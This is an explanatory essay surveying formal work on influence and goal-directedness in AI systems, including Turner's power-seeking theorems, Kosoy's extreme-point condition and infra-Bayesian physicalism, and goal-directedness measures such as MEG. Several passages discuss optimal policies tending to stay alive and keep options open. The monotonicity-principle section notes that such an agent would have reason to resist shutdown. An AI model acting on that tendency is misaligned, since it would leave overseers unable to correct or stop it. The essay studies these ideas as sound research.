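One reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepted the mathematics but thought that the theorem still depended on a hidden choice of which properties of the final state matter. People who talk about preferences over final states usually have in mind a few properties, such as money or resources, and ignore the rest. The reader argued that without this choice, we could take any system, look at its effects on some distant region and define a utility function that favours exactly those effects, so every system would count as optimising something far away.

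According to Wentworth, the theorem needs only a notion of space and time, to define what is far away, and this is a much weaker assumption than a notion of resources.

The noisy log suggests that the reader was right. The strip of paper could sit in another building for a year before anyone looked at it, and all four policies would still pass. We can use a notion of space and time to say that the strip is far away, but not to justify ignoring what is printed on it. To ignore the printing, we have to treat strips with different printing as the same outcome, much as Wei Dai proposed merging outcomes that nobody is likely to care about.

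Wentworth is right that distance matters in practice. Near the system, its actions are part of what happens, so we have to remove them from the outcomes deliberately. Further away, most traces of them are too faint to detect. If we count only measurable differences, many paths lead to the same outcome, and the theorem excludes many policies. But we then have to set a limit on what is measurable, because the extreme-point condition counts differences of any size.

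### What most utility functions favour

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, approached the choice of outcomes by asking what most utility functions favour, rather than whether some utility function favours a policy. His example is a system that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies" and nothing it does afterwards affects the image, but if it flips pixel 2 first, it keeps full control.

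Suppose the image has 100 × 100 pixels. After flipping pixel 1, the system can observe only one sequence of images. After flipping pixel 2, it can choose one of the 10,000 pixels 49 more times, so it can bring about 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ different sequences.

Any utility function over observation histories has variants that assign the same utilities to the histories in a different order. Any history could be the best one, but only one history follows flipping pixel 1. Turner concluded that, for any such utility function, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 variants favour flipping pixel 2, or at least don't favour flipping pixel 1.

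The tendency to stay alive disappears when the utility function is defined over full histories. A dead system's actions no longer change the image, but the history still records them, so there are 10¹⁹⁶ histories after either first action. For every variant that favours pixel 2, swapping the two sets of utilities gives one that favours pixel 1. Turner remarked that the best policy for a typical function of this kind would look like random twitching.

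Rewards that depend only on the state fall in between. Turner used an image of 2 × 2 pixels, for which a surviving system can produce 4⁴⁹ sequences of images, or about 3 × 10²⁹. But if the system maximises its average reward and stays forever in its final state, only that state matters. Turner counted 16 possible final images for a system that survives and one for a system that dies, so at least 16 out of 17 variants favour survival. (The system has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so only eight of the 16 images are possible at the end, and the bound becomes eight out of nine.) The tendency is much weaker than for observation histories because there are far fewer final images than sequences.

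*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which Turner co-wrote, proves a more general result for rewards on states. It treats two actions as equivalent if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. In a button machine with its wires cut and nothing to record the presses, L and R would be equivalent. When two actions are not equivalent, and one leaves open a copy of everything the other does and possibly more, that action is at least as good for most reward functions. This is because whenever a reward function favours the more restrictive action, swapping the rewards of matching states gives a reward function that favours the less restrictive one. The argument needs states that match, so having more options isn't enough by itself.

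A much older experiment with chess programs found something similar. These programs look several moves ahead and score the positions they find. When researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, programs that looked further ahead still beat those that didn't. Looking ahead favoured moves that left more legal moves open, because a larger set of later positions is more likely to contain a very high random score. Having more legal moves is also useful in real chess. A program that scores only its immediate moves doesn't favour keeping moves open, and a commenter compared such a program to a utility function over full histories.

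Kosoy's condition tests whether a policy is optimal for at least one utility function, so Turner's counts don't change which policies pass. But they show how much we could predict about a system that passes. If the outcomes include the system's actions, we can predict almost nothing, because no kind of behaviour is more common among the optimal policies than any other. If the outcomes include only observations, we have some reason to expect the system to keep its options open, unless its utility function is unusual.

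### Echoes, reversible worlds and Turner's later view

Turner noticed that the difference between observation histories and full histories stops mattering if each observation includes the system's previous action, as with the screen on the button machine. A utility function over observations can then do everything that one over full histories can, and the tendency to stay alive disappears.

The tendency also disappears in a world that is reversible and fully visible to the system, because each sequence of actions then leads to its own distinct state. The state of the whole world records the actions, as the printed log did. The image of pixels doesn't record them this way, because flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 gives the same image as flipping them in the other order. Turner added that reversibility isn't enough to remove the tendency if the system can see only part of the world.

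In May 2023, Turner added a note calling the work "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think it treated rewards as a system's goals. In practice, rewards are signals that change a neural network during training, and the trained network doesn't follow an optimal policy. This is a good reason not to use the figure of 10¹⁹⁶ to predict what real AI systems will do. It matters less for the definition of influence, because comparing outcome spaces is a matter of counting and doesn't depend on training.

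### Who decides what the states are

A commenter named Ofer thought that the result for full histories implied too much. To any environment, we can add a device that records the system's actions and affects nothing else. The possible states then form a tree whose branches never meet, and the tendency to keep options open vanishes. Ofer found it hard to believe that such a minor addition could matter, and pointed out that a security camera in the room might have the same effect.

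Turner accepted that the tendency vanishes for most goals over the enlarged set of states. But he still expected it in practice, because people give AI systems goals with much more structure, which wouldn't normally depend on the record. He also thought a camera differed from Ofer's device, because a camera has no more of a robot's actions to film once the robot has been destroyed, while the device would go on recording choices that no longer had any effect.

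In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that the way a system works and the rules of its task determine which states there are. This answers the broader worry that we can get any result by redrawing the states. Turner used to accept the argument that one state could be treated as a million states that merely look alike to us, so that most reward functions would favour going there. But in Pac-Man, for instance, nobody can make losing attractive by declaring that the "game over" screen stands for an enormous number of different states, if the program receives the same input each time.

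A commenter objected that this only moves the choice elsewhere, because someone still has to choose the program's inputs. The problem is worse for a definition of influence. If the states are whatever the system's software can distinguish, a robot that stores a list of its past twitches is in a different state for each possible list. All its deterministic policies would satisfy the definition, but they would no longer do so if an engineer deleted the list.

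## Unknown probabilities and influence over computations

The examples so far assume that each policy gives every outcome a definite probability. Kosoy also considered systems that face unknown probabilities. Her third repair, which treats outcomes as facts about the computations the physical world runs, relies on the same mathematics.

### Neither chance nor ambiguity

Three urns hold three balls each. The first contains at least one black ball, the second at least one white ball, and the third at least one of each. Someone we know nothing about chose the colours of the other balls, perhaps at random. A system picks an urn and draws a ball, and the outcome is 1 if the ball is white and 0 if it is black. The probability of 1 could be anything from 0 to 2/3 for the first urn, from 1/3 to 1 for the second, and from 1/3 to 2/3 for the third. Kosoy uses the same three intervals as an abstract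 example.

Each interval is a credal set, a set of probability distributions any of which might be the right one. A system can now leave an outcome to chance, as before, or to ambiguity, by accepting a wider range of probabilities than it had to. Kosoy's extended condition excludes both by requiring that the credal set a system selects is not a mixture of two different options and that no option lies strictly inside it.

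The options here include every credal set we can build by mixing and joining the available ones. Mixing two intervals averages their endpoints, so choosing between the first two urns with a fair coin gives [1/6, 5/6]. Joining them gives the smallest interval that contains both, [0, 1], which describes the case where some unknown process picks the urn.

The third urn meets the condition. Every interval we get by mixing and joining the three intervals has a lower end of at most 1/3 and an upper end of at least 2/3, so none lies strictly inside [1/3, 2/3]. Two of these intervals can average to [1/3, 2/3] only if both equal it. The first two urns fail because each of their intervals contains the third urn's. If every credal set contains just one distribution, no option can lie strictly inside another, and the condition reduces to the original extreme-point condition.

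Kosoy's first version of this condition was too weak, as harfe pointed out. Suppose the available intervals are [0, *x*] for every *x* from 0 to 1. The first version allowed a system to select [0, 1], which represents complete ignorance. With harfe's suggested correction, the system can select only [0, 0], so it has to make 0 certain.

### Influential systems as pessimists

A system needs some way to compare credal sets. Maximin judges each option by its worst case, the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and picks the option whose worst case is best. If white is worth 1 and black is worth 0, the three urns have worst cases of 0, 1/3 and 1/3.

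Kosoy concludes that influential systems must be pessimists in this sense. An optimist who wants white and looks only at best cases values the urns at 2/3, 1 and 2/3. Someone who averages the best and worst cases values them at 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2. Both pick the second urn and fail the condition. Kosoy's explanation is that optimists tend to give up influence because they expect nature to decide in their favour.

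The second urn is still a reasonable choice for a system that wants white. It differs from the third only in having a ball of unknown colour in place of a black one, which can't lower the chance of drawing white and might raise it. Even a pessimist could reasonably use this difference to break the tie between the two urns' worst cases, which are both 1/3. The condition excludes the second urn anyway, because it treats a more open outcome as a loss of influence whatever the system wants.

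The verdicts also depend on what we know about the urns. If we learn that a fair coin decided the colour of each unknown ball, the probabilities of white become 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2. The third urn is now the even mixture of the other two and fails, while the first two pass. All three verdicts have reversed, although the balls may be the same as before. Anyone who applies the condition therefore has to decide whose knowledge the probabilities should reflect.

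### Utility functions that depend on a coin

The third urn passes, but no ordinary utility function makes it the only best choice. It ties with the second urn if white is worth more than black, with the first if black is worth more, and with both if the colors are worth the same.

We can break these ties by flipping a fair coin, after the system has picked an urn, to determine which colour is worth 1.

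| | First urn | Second urn | Third urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case if white is worth 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Worst case if black is worth 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The third urn is now the only best choice. The coin doesn't have to be fair, as long as it can land either way. But this ranking depends on the table using a separate worst case for each result of the toss, as if whoever filled the urns could see the coin land first. If the probability of white had to be the same for both results, every urn would be worth 1/2.

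Kosoy uses the term "utility hyperfunction" for a utility function that depends on an extra random variable in this way. She conjectured that for any credal set that meets the condition, there is a sequence of hyperfunctions, each with a single best option, whose best options converge to the one the system selects.

With finitely many outcomes and a finite available set, the conjecture is true, and a single hyperfunction is enough. The proof again uses a separating surface. For each utility function, we subtract the worst case of each of the *n* other options from the worst case of the selected one. This gives *n* numbers, which we can treat as a point in *n*-dimensional space. A hyperfunction averages over utility functions, so it corresponds to a mixture of these points. If some mixture has all *n* numbers above zero, the corresponding hyperfunction makes the selected option the only best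 one.

If no mixture makes all the numbers positive, a flat surface separates the mixtures from the region where all the numbers are positive. The weights that define the surface can't be negative, and we can scale them to add up to 1, so they serve as probabilities for choosing among the other options. This random choice has a worst case at least as good as the selected option's under every utility function. That is possible only if its credal set is contained in or equal to the selected option's credal set, which the condition rules out.

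For infinite sets, where the sequence may be necessary, there seems to be no published proof or counterexample.

Hyperfunctions have drawbacks even where they exist. We can rewrite one as an ordinary utility function by adding the coin to the outcome as a hidden variable. Kosoy noted that functions built this way cause problems for learning, and thought they probably do for computation too. She suggested that a notion of maximal influence under limited computing power might lead back to maximin with an ordinary utility function.

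The contrived utility function still works when probabilities are unknown. It gives the highest possible score to a system that follows the policy the function was built for, whatever the system observes, so the system's worst-case score is also the highest possible. If the outcomes include the system's actions, any policy can therefore satisfy the extended condition, just as it could the original.

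### Which computations the world runs

A record of what a system observes can also be a poor guide to its influence. A robot that throws a towel over its camera determines almost everything the camera will show from then on, but it has only moved a towel. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021) used the same example against theories that model the world purely through an agent's actions and observations. In such a theory, "when the camera goes black, the laws of physics change" is a fairly simple hypothesis, even though it is very complicated in terms of fundamental physics, where cameras have no special role.

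Their theory treats the agent as part of the universe. Kosoy proposed taking the outcomes for the extreme-point condition from this theory, where each outcome is a set of facts about which computations the universe runs.

The theory starts with a list of programs and every way of assigning results to them, including wrong ones. Each complete assignment is a "computational universe". The theory also uses a set of possible physical states, which can vary with the theory of physics. A hypothesis is a credal set over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state, so it describes how the results of programs are related to the state of the world.

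Each physical state leaves some computational universes open. A computation counts as running if it has the same result in all of them. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. If the answer is 63 in every open universe, something in the physical world has computed 7 × 9. If the answer is 16 in one and 42 in another, nothing in the physical world can depend on it, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

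Kosoy and Appel call the step from a hypothesis to these sets the bridge transform. The transform may leave several results possible only if replacing any of them with any other, without changing the physical state, gives something the hypothesis still allows.

For example, suppose the button machine's second press is always L, a single program decides the first, and the physical state is just the light. We know nothing about which button the program will choose. The light comes on with probability 0.2 if the program returns L and 0.8 if it returns R. These two distributions overlap. With probability 0.2 the light is on whatever the program returns, and with probability 0.2 it is off either way. With the remaining probability of 0.6, the light is on after R and off after L, so it reveals the program's result. The program therefore runs with probability at least 0.6.

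Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any program with two possible results, the maximum probability that it isn't running equals the overlap between the two distributions. If someone cuts the machine's wires, the distributions overlap completely, and the light gives no reason to think that the program is running.

The calculation works only because we didn't know what the program would return. If we had been certain of L, no physical state could have left R possible, and the program would have counted as running even with the wires cut. Kosoy said in the discussion of the theory that the universe is always running 2 + 2. With ordinary probabilities instead of credal sets, nearly every program would always count as running.

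This again raises the question of whose ignorance counts. If a hypothesis takes a mathematical fact for granted, the fact always counts as part of the physical world. Kosoy and Appel left open whether there is an objective answer about which computations are running. They suggested there might be, because an agent that learns a fact is itself physical, so its knowledge becomes part of the state of the world.

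### Events that nobody observes

Outcomes of this kind can include things the agent never sees. Suppose an agent wants there to be more diamonds. We choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and write a program that computes the next state of the world from its current state, the agent's action and anything else the agent doesn't control. A history with diamonds in it counts as real if the world runs this program at every step and the agent's actions and observations in that history match what the agent's own program did. The diamonds then count equally whether or not the agent sees them.

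Kosoy and Appel worked out a similar case with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. An agent might want as many gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) as possible. A patch of the grid's history counts as real if the physical world fixes the state of every cell in it, including all the earlier cells that the later ones depend on. They expected the method to work for human values too, with a "theory of people" in place of the rules for cells, but they didn't know how to handle physics that involves chance.

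The outcome space doesn't depend on a system's sensors or motors, so we could test a robot with a camera, a program that only sends email and a system with no sensors against the same outcomes. This is an advantage over defining influence by counting observations, even late ones.

But somebody still has to choose the list of programs. Ogren takes the list to cover the computations "we care about". If it includes programs that describe how people's lives go, the condition will test for influence over people's lives. If it includes a program that describes a robot's exact sequence of twitches, the twitching robot may again satisfy the condition.

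### The agent's own program

An agent's policy is itself the result of a computation, so the contrived utility function may reappear here. Kosoy didn't address this when she proposed the repair, but a theorem from the 2021 work suggests that it does.

The theorem covers an agent with a clear boundary between itself and its environment, where the environment responds only to what has actually happened. Kosoy and Appel show how to turn any loss function on full histories of actions and observations into a loss function on facts about computations, and prove that every policy keeps the same expected loss. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, and the contrived utility function is defined on full histories, so we can translate it the same way. The policy it was built for still scores highest, and every policy that leads to different histories still scores lower. If this inference is right,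 every deterministic policy passes again, at least in the cases the theorem covers.

The same thing happens in the button machine if we add the buttons to the physical state. The two distributions no longer overlap, because a lowered button shows exactly what the program returned. The program now runs for certain, even with the wires cut, and a utility function can reward the fact that it returned L.

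Leaving facts about the agent's own program out of the outcomes probably doesn't solve the problem. The program that computes the next state of the world takes the agent's action as an input. If the agent presses L, that program computes how the machine responds to L rather than to R, and a utility function can reward one of these computations over the other. We would have to exclude them as well, along with the computations that describe a worn spring or a printed log. Changing the outcomes from observations to computations lets the definition cover distant events, but it doesn't separate those events from the traces of the agent's actions.

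### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that one isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal the computation. An agent that prepares for the worst case therefore gains nothing from a utility function that rewards the absence of a computation. Kosoy and Appel prove that we can replace any such function with one that never increases when fewer computations run, without changing any of the agent's expected utilities. They call this restriction on utility functions the monotonicity principle.

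Kosoy explained it with an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent can prefer either room to the other, but it must consider having both experiences at least as good as having only one, and having one at least as good as having neither.

This has the odd consequence that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and an extra world with no connection to ours can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and another copy of itself can never do harm. Kosoy and Appel noted that such an agent would have reason to resist being shut down.

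A commenter objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the theory could describe humans. Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know. The original post had listed some possibilities: that humans don't really think of themselves as ordinary parts of the universe, that something in the mathematics is wrong, that an agent can never be sure what follows death, or that we should accept the principle. About a year later, Kosoy wrote in a review that she still considered this the strongest objection to the theory, and that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

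The principle also causes trouble for the definition of influence, although this too is an inference. Suppose we leave the system's own program out of the outcomes, and the system can either start a computer that runs some other program or smash the computer. The program certainly runs if the system starts the computer, but it may or may not be running somewhere else if the system smashes it. Smashing therefore allows every outcome that starting allows, and more. Because the credal set for starting lies strictly inside the credal set for smashing, smashing does not satisfy the definition. A system could never satisfy it by preventing a computation that it could have allowed, which is a serious fault in a definition meant to identify dangerous systems.

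### A version without the principle

Kosoy later sketched a version of the theory that drops the principle by assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must. Ogren's full definitions start from those results of the original bridge transform in which as few computations as possible are running, then add only what consistency requires. Smashing the computer now leads to an outcome in which the program isn't running. Neither option's credal set lies inside the other's, so both pass.

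Kosoy and Appel considered a similar shortcut in 2021. They expected it to damage an agent's ability to learn, because a more detailed description of the world would no longer always agree with a rougher one. Kosoy still thinks the old principle reflects a real limit on learning, even though the new version doesn't impose it on preferences. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident that one isn't. Attempts to measure influence in this setting would face the same limit when a system's main effect was to prevent something.

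By December 2025, Kosoy was calling the theory Formal Computational Realism, partly because the new name fits the vocabulary of academic philosophy better. She also thought the theory could count as a rejection of physicalism, since it treats a theory of physics as meaningless without beliefs about mathematics.

Kosoy's later work on it has mostly been about learning. In general, an agent can't learn which physical universe it lives in by trial and error, because some mistakes are irreversible. It can learn about mathematics by running computations, if it can ignore their side effects. In a comment that December, Kosoy argued that agents should therefore stick to their prior beliefs about physics but learn about logic from experience. She left part of the formal proof for future work. Her undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists her group's main topics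 as learning from reusable parts, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions between several agents.

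## Preferring simple utility functions

The repairs described so far change what counts as an outcome. Others leave outcomes unchanged, with actions still included, and penalise complicated utility functions. The goal of having a light on can be stated in a few words, but stating the contrived utility function for an arbitrary policy requires listing everything the policy prescribes.

### Description length

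The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it in a given programming language. A string of a million zeros has a short description because a short program can print a zero a million times, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't have a short description.

Each ten-step policy in the earlier count has 1,023 instructions. Every instruction is L or R, so a plain list takes 1,023 bits. Most policies have no description much shorter than that. There are 2¹⁰²³ policies but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs of 1,013 bits or less, so fewer than one policy in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the list.

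The contrived utility function consists of the same list plus a short routine that compares a history with it. The routine is the same for every policy, so the function also takes about 1,023 bits. We can recover the policy from the function by finding the action that raises the score after each sequence of observations. So if we learn that a system maximises this function, we learn no more than we would from the list.

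No other utility function does much better for a typical policy. Since the selected lottery has to be the only maximiser, a program that contains the utility function and the environment's probabilities can try every policy and print the best one. If the utility function and the environment were both simple, this program would be a short description of the policy, and most policies don't have one. (Instructions for observations that never occur are an exception, since no utility function can fix those.)

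Suppose we accept a system only if some utility function of fewer than 100 bits singles out its policy. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ such functions, and each singles out at most one policy, so fewer than one policy in 2⁹²³ passes. By contrast, every policy satisfies the extreme-point condition over full histories.

### Simple goals and simple policies

Demski suggested such a penalty in a discussion with Ngo. He accepted that utility theory rules out no policy, but pointed out that assuming simple beliefs and a simple utility function leads to very different predictions from assuming a simple policy. The first assumption probably works better for a person in an unusual situation with time to think. Demski suspected that if habits and rules predicted people well enough, we would never have started talking about their goals.

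On this view, the claim that capable systems maximise utility is the empirical claim that simple utility functions will tend to explain what they do. Demski wasn't sure how to argue for this claim and didn't think the usual coherence arguments were enough. Ngo objected that many people follow rules, such as never lying, that require a very complicated utility function over consequences. Demski agreed that a simple policy often describes people better, and proposed using both kinds of description.

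Krueger made the related point that a policy that responds to long histories in an effectively random way needs a look-up table, which soon becomes larger than the universe. With two possible observations at each step, a 266-step policy has more instructions than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10⁸⁰). Any AI that people build must therefore be far simpler than a typical policy. Shah replied that someone could still build the twitching robot. This is true because the robot ignores its observations and needs only one instruction per step, or 266 in all.

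In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximiser. We can predict a robot that only twitches with a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the ones the contrived utility function rewards would be much longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, by contrast, we could work through the code by hand to find its next move, but it is much quicker to think about how to win.

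Shah thought this captured an important idea, but that as an argument about danger it would also apply to harmless machines. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet this gives them no reason to fear that laptops will take over. Another commenter objected that to find out whether a maximiser is the best model of an AI system, we have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

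### The lectern that wants to stay put

The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the same problem decades earlier in *True Believers* (1981). He describes the intentional strategy, which is to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works for people and most animals, and sometimes for much simpler things. For example, an electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best.

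Dennett then considers the lectern in a lecture hall. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this made the lectern a believer, everything would be one. Dennett answers that the strategy gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, because we knew the lectern would do nothing and chose a belief and a desire to match. To count as a believer, a system must be "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy.

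The lectern's supposed desire can be stated briefly, unlike the contrived utility function for an arbitrary policy, so a limit on length would not exclude that desire. But attributing the desire to the lectern adds nothing, because "the lectern stays where it is" is just as short.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the utility function it maximises, with some allowance for mistakes. Both kinds of description start with equal odds, and Bayes' rule then gives

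P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d),

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and *M*_d is the same average for devices. In these averages, a description of ℓ bits can have a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it.

A falling stone is classified as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. Orseau and colleagues contrast the stone with the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current position, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. A thermostat is borderline, because a rule about when to heat and a goal of staying near a set temperature are about equally simple.

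The test used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle can move up, down, left or right. Each possible agent has the single goal of reaching a particular balloon. Each possible device chooses a move based on the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead. These inputs have 24 combinations, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, more than 10¹⁴. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability under the agent and device descriptions. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

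| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds that the triangle is an agent are about 940 to 1 when it goes straight to the magenta balloon. For the random path, the probability that it is a device is 0.92, but neither the agent nor the device explains the path well. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than both.

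Another path heads for one balloon and then changes direction towards a second. It scores 92.1 if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, 64.5 as a device, and 30.3 if an agent can switch goals. Whether the observer classifies the path as an agent's or a device's therefore depends on which agents the observer considers. The experiment excludes contrived utility functions only because Orseau and colleagues limited the goals to four balloons.

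They point out a problem with the general version, which bases its weights on description length. A program that takes a utility function and works out the best actions is also a device. A system's shortest description as a device is therefore longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of that program, however long the goal takes to pursue. They suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But agents are then not penalised for the time they spend planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. They therefore suggest penalising utility functions more heavily, for example by weighting one of description length ℓ by 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The theory doesn't determine how much heavier this penalty should be.

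### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compute a score instead of a probability. They choose some variables that the system might care about and measure how much better we can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function over them. They call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

In their example, a mouse stands between two places, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either. The mouse sees where it is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For every level of success that the mouse could achieve, we find the policy that reaches this level while otherwise being as random as possible. In a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β says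 how strongly the mouse pursues the goal. Then we take the policy that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour and subtract the accuracy of a uniformly random guess:

MEG = max over β of E[log *p*_β(action) − log(1/number of actions)].

The average is over what the mouse actually does. The best prediction has an average logarithm of −0.50 and a random guess has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

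We can apply this to the button machine by treating the two presses as a single choice among four pairs. Suppose the only variable is the light. A high β predicts RL almost with certainty, so a system that always plays RL scores log 4, or about 1.39. A system that always plays LL gets the same score, because MacDermott and colleagues treat avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as seeking it. No value of β gives LR or RR a probability above 1/4, which is what a random guess gives them, so both score 0. The extreme-point condition excludes the same two policies when the outcome is only the light.

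The methods give different results once someone cuts the wires. The light then has the same chance of coming on whatever the system does, so every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy that achieves it is a uniformly random one, which predicts the system's choices no better than a random guess, so every system scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for any set of variables that the system can't affect. The player at the broken machine still satisfies the extreme-point condition.

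However, if the utility function can depend on the presses themselves, all four policies score the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. They avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the chosen variables, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. MEG therefore depends on narrower outcomes and has the same weaknesses as they do. For example, when the printed log is only 51% accurate, a system that plays LR still scores the full 1.39 for its effect on the log, because β can be made large enough to compensate for any weakness in the effect.

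One of their theorems shows that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. This is because we can turn any utility function about next week into one about tomorrow by averaging over what will follow. Choosing later variables as the target can therefore lower the score but not raise it, which fits Wentworth's emphasis on distant targets.

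MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 4 × 10 squares with a cliff along the top, where a wind sometimes pushes the system towards the edge. The reward is 10 for entering the goal square, −10 for falling off and −1 for every other square. For this reward function, an otherwise optimal system that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 on the measure. It scored 0.20 when it moved at random 50% of the time, and almost zero at 90%. When they instead used a small neural network to search for the utility function over positions that best fitted the behaviour, the same systems scored 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09.

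The scores also depended on how hard the goal was. An optimal system scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal, but 16.8 when three did. Many policies do well at an easy task, so success at it is weaker evidence of a goal. The neural network still gave scores of 32 to 35, because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal fitted its behavior better. Depending on difficulty would be a drawback in a measure of influence, because making a task easier lowers the score for the intended goal even though the system may have as much power over the outcome as before.

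### Policies that many goals produce

MEG picks the single utility function that fits best. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look instead at how often a policy would result from a randomly chosen goal. They compare two ways of generating policies. One picks a policy directly, with every policy equally likely. The other draws a random reward function and then finds an optimal or nearly optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

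*G*(π) = P(π | drawn through a reward function) / P(π | drawn directly).

If the light is the only outcome in the button machine, a random utility function is equally likely to favour "on" or "off", so it leads to RL half the time and LL half the time. Drawing a policy directly gives each of the four a probability of 1/4, so *G* is 2 for RL and LL, and 0 for LR and RR. If the utility function instead ignores the light and assigns independent random values to the four pairs of presses, each pair is equally likely to be best. *G* is then 1 for all of them, which shows how little we learn from a goal that concerns only the system's own actions.

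Xu and Rivera add a preference for simplicity by sampling sparse reward functions, which give a significant reward in only a few places. The ratio can be calculated exactly in few environments, so they train a classifier to guess how a policy came about. If the classifier gives a probability of *p* that the policy came through a reward function, and both sources were equally common in training, then *G* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

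The experiment used 10,000 small generated environments, each with ten states and four actions, including one that leaves the state unchanged. How often a policy stayed in the same state was the most useful clue to whether it had been drawn directly or obtained through a reward function. Policies that often stayed put were more likely to have been drawn directly, while those obtained through reward functions tended to pass through states with more exits. Idleness is therefore some evidence that a system's policy did not come from a reward function, although an idle system is still optimal if its current state has the highest reward.

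The method had little information to use in environments where every action led to random states. Across 10,000 random reward functions, the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times, about as often as if the policies had been drawn directly. The classifiers also failed a check in a game where a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the scores hardly changed.

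They also tried the experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. They trained some copies on the errors at every word fragment in a set of maths solutions, and others on the error at one random fragment in each solution. A classifier that looked at the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart, even when it had been trained on a different set of maths problems. It placed models trained on ten fragments between the two groups. Sparse training evidently makes a detectable difference to a model's internal activity, but the experiment doesn't show that this difference has anything to do with pursuing a goal.

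### Systems that do nothing

A penalty on complicated utility functions does not exclude a system whose policy is simple. Suppose a system could act but always does nothing. We can contrive a utility function for it that counts the steps on which it does nothing, and we can write that function in one line of code. Any complexity limit that allows ordinary goals, such as keeping a light on, will also allow this function. A simplicity requirement alone would therefore count an inert object as an agent, as long as we describe its inertia as a choice.

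A simplicity requirement can also admit the twitching robot. If the robot follows a list of a million truly random numbers, its contrived utility function takes about a million bits to describe. But a short program can produce a million numbers that look just as random, and a robot that follows those numbers has a simple contrived function, which only compares its twitches with the program's output. The second robot therefore passes while the first fails, although they look the same from outside and have equally little effect on the world.

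Comparing the goal with the policy, as Fernandez does, deals with both cases. "It wants to do nothing" is no shorter than "it does nothing", so the goal explains nothing. Kosoy proposed a measure of this kind in 2023, which Xu and Rivera write as

*g*(π) = sup over *u* and *M* of [min *K*(π′) − *K*(*u*, *M*)],

where *K* is description length, *u* is a utility function and *M* is a programming language that determines the system's prior beliefs. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by the standard of *u*. A high value means that the goal is simple but every policy that achieves as much is complicated. A system that does nothing can't score more than the few bits its own policy takes, since that policy is one of those in the minimum. Xu and Rivera note that random policies also score close to zero, while AIXI, which no computer can run, scores infinity.

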